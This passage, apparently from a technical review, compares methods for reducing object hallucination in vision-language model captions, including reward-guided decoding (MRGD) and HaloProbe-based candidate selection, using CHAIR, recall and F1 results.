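These reductions are large, but they could come partly from naming fewer objects. Peng and colleagues prefer clean sentences that mention something already in the description, as in the example above, which could teach the model to return to those objects instead of introducing new ones. When they used only clean sentences that mentioned no earlier objects, 4.6 percent of descriptions had an error, so the reduction does not depend on this preference. However, that version used 14,000 pairs, and the error rate does not measure coverage.

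GPT-4o-mini also rated how detailed the descriptions were, and the average rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10. The rating prompt contains only the description, not the image, so a convincing false detail could raise the score. Lee found that four other preference-trained versions of the same model had lower recall than the original model stopped early, and SENTINEL needs the same comparison.

### Choosing the next sentence

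A model can also produce several possible continuations and keep the best one, which requires no change to the model. Feng and colleagues proposed an early version of this, Differentiated Beam Decoding, in 2024. It searches for separate facts about the picture in parallel, then selects some and combines them into a caption. They evaluated it with their own measures of precision and recall instead of CHAIR, so its results are hard to compare with later ones.

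Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding*, let the user decide how much precision and recall should matter. Their method, MRGD, generates 30 candidates for each sentence and gives the caption so far, with each candidate added, two scores. A small VLM trained on pairs of accurate and hallucinated answers estimates precision. For recall, an object detector lists what is in the picture, and a program calculates how much of the list the caption mentions. The combined score is:

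score = w × precision score + (1 − w) × recall score

Suppose one candidate for the frisbee caption has a precision score of 0.9 and a recall score of 0.5, while another that adds the bench scores 0.6 and 0.7. The first has the higher combined score when w = 1 (0.9 to 0.6), but the second does when w = 0.25 (0.675 to 0.6). MRGD adds the higher-scoring candidate to the caption and repeats the process until the model ends the text.

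The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 5,000 COCO pictures and the AMBER benchmark.

| Method | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Recall | Length | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 15.1% | 48.9% | 81.3% | 90 | 7.6% | 49.3% |
| MRGD, w = 1 | 4.5% | 18.2% | 76.0% | 96 | 3.4% | 52.4% |
| MRGD, w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 22.5% | 78.6% | 98 | 4.4% | 60.8% |
| MRGD, w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 32.6% | 81.6% | 105 | 6.5% | 63.8% |
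| MRGD, w = 0 | 24.2% | 73.4% | 85.2% | 109 | 14.8% | 64.3% |

Setting w = 0.25 roughly halves CHAIRi compared with greedy decoding, with almost the same recall and longer captions. CHAIRs also falls by a third, so repeated mentions of real objects cannot explain the whole gain. Among these methods, this is the clearest gain at nearly equal recall.

Setting w = 1 loses some recall, but it reduces hallucination much more than stopping early would for a similar loss. In Lee's tests, the same model stopped early still had a CHAIRi of 10.6 percent at a similar recall. The two tests used different pictures, but the original model scored similarly in both.

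Newer models also hallucinate less at nearly the same recall, though the improvement is smaller. With w = 0.5, Llama-3.2-Vision's CHAIRi fell from 5.8 to 4.8 percent while its recall stayed at 71.5 percent. SmolVLM-2's CHAIRi fell from 6.1 to 5.0 percent and its recall from 70.2 to 69.9 percent, with slightly shorter captions.

The choice of detector can make the gain look better on a particular benchmark. Mañas and colleagues normally used OWLv2, which is not limited to a fixed list of objects. When they replaced it with DETR and set w to 0.5, recall on COCO rose from 78.6 to 82.0 percent with almost no change in CHAIRi, but coverage on AMBER fell from 60.8 to 53.5 percent. DETR is usually trained on COCO's categories, so it probably steers captions towards the objects that CHAIR counts.

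Checking every sentence is much more efficient than choosing among finished captions. With w = 1, choosing from five candidates for each sentence gave a lower CHAIRi than choosing from 30 complete captions. This might be because accurate early sentences prevent later errors, but choosing by sentence also allows many more combinations, with five options at each of five sentences giving 3,125 possible captions.

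The main drawback of MRGD is that it is slow. Generating a caption took 14.8 seconds with 30 candidates, compared with 1.35 seconds for greedy decoding. With 10 candidates, it took 6.8 seconds, and CHAIRi was 5.8 percent. MRGD also scores sentences only on their objects, so it could still select one that puts the right objects in the wrong places.

### Choosing with HaloProbe

Zohrabi and colleagues use HaloProbe, their hallucination detector from the section on attention, to choose among continuations. The model generates five candidates of up to 20 tokens, and HaloProbe estimates whether each object in them is real. The method keeps the candidate with the lowest score:

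score = H + h − 0.1 × (C + c)

H and C are the numbers of object mentions that HaloProbe judges hallucinated and correct, and h and c are the sums of its confidence in those judgements. For example, "The dog jumps for the frisbee" has two mentions judged correct. If their confidence adds up to 1.9, the score is −0.1 × 3.9 = −0.39. A candidate with the same two correct mentions and a backpack flagged as hallucinated with a confidence of 0.8 scores about 1.4, so the first candidate is preferred.

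One mention judged false therefore outweighs about ten judged correct. Mentioning a real object again also raises the score as much as mentioning a new one, so the score does little to reward covering more of the picture.

The table compares this method with ordinary beam search, which keeps several possible texts and returns the most probable one.

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
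| LLaVA-1.5 | 52.0% → 25.2% | 15.6% → 7.2% | 74.6% → 76.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 25.8% → 15.6% | 7.9% → 4.9% | 74.9% → 75.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 34.6% → 15.0% | 9.5% → 5.2% | 73.7% → 74.0% |

Hallucination falls sharply in all three models, but F1 barely changes. Precision must have risen because CHAIRi fell, so recall almost certainly dropped. Early stopping had much the same effect on LLaVA-1.5 in Lee's tests. HaloProbe raised F1 by 1.5 points on LLaVA-1.5, which suggests a small advantage over early stopping, but its gains on the two newer models are too small to show one.

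Zohrabi and colleagues also tried marking, in finished captions, the objects they suspected were hallucinated and having GPT-5 delete them. For Qwen3-VL with greedy decoding, this lowered CHAIRs from 24.8 to 12.2 percent and left F1 unchanged at 74.6 percent. They told GPT-5 not to add objects, so the steady F1 implies that it also deleted some real ones.
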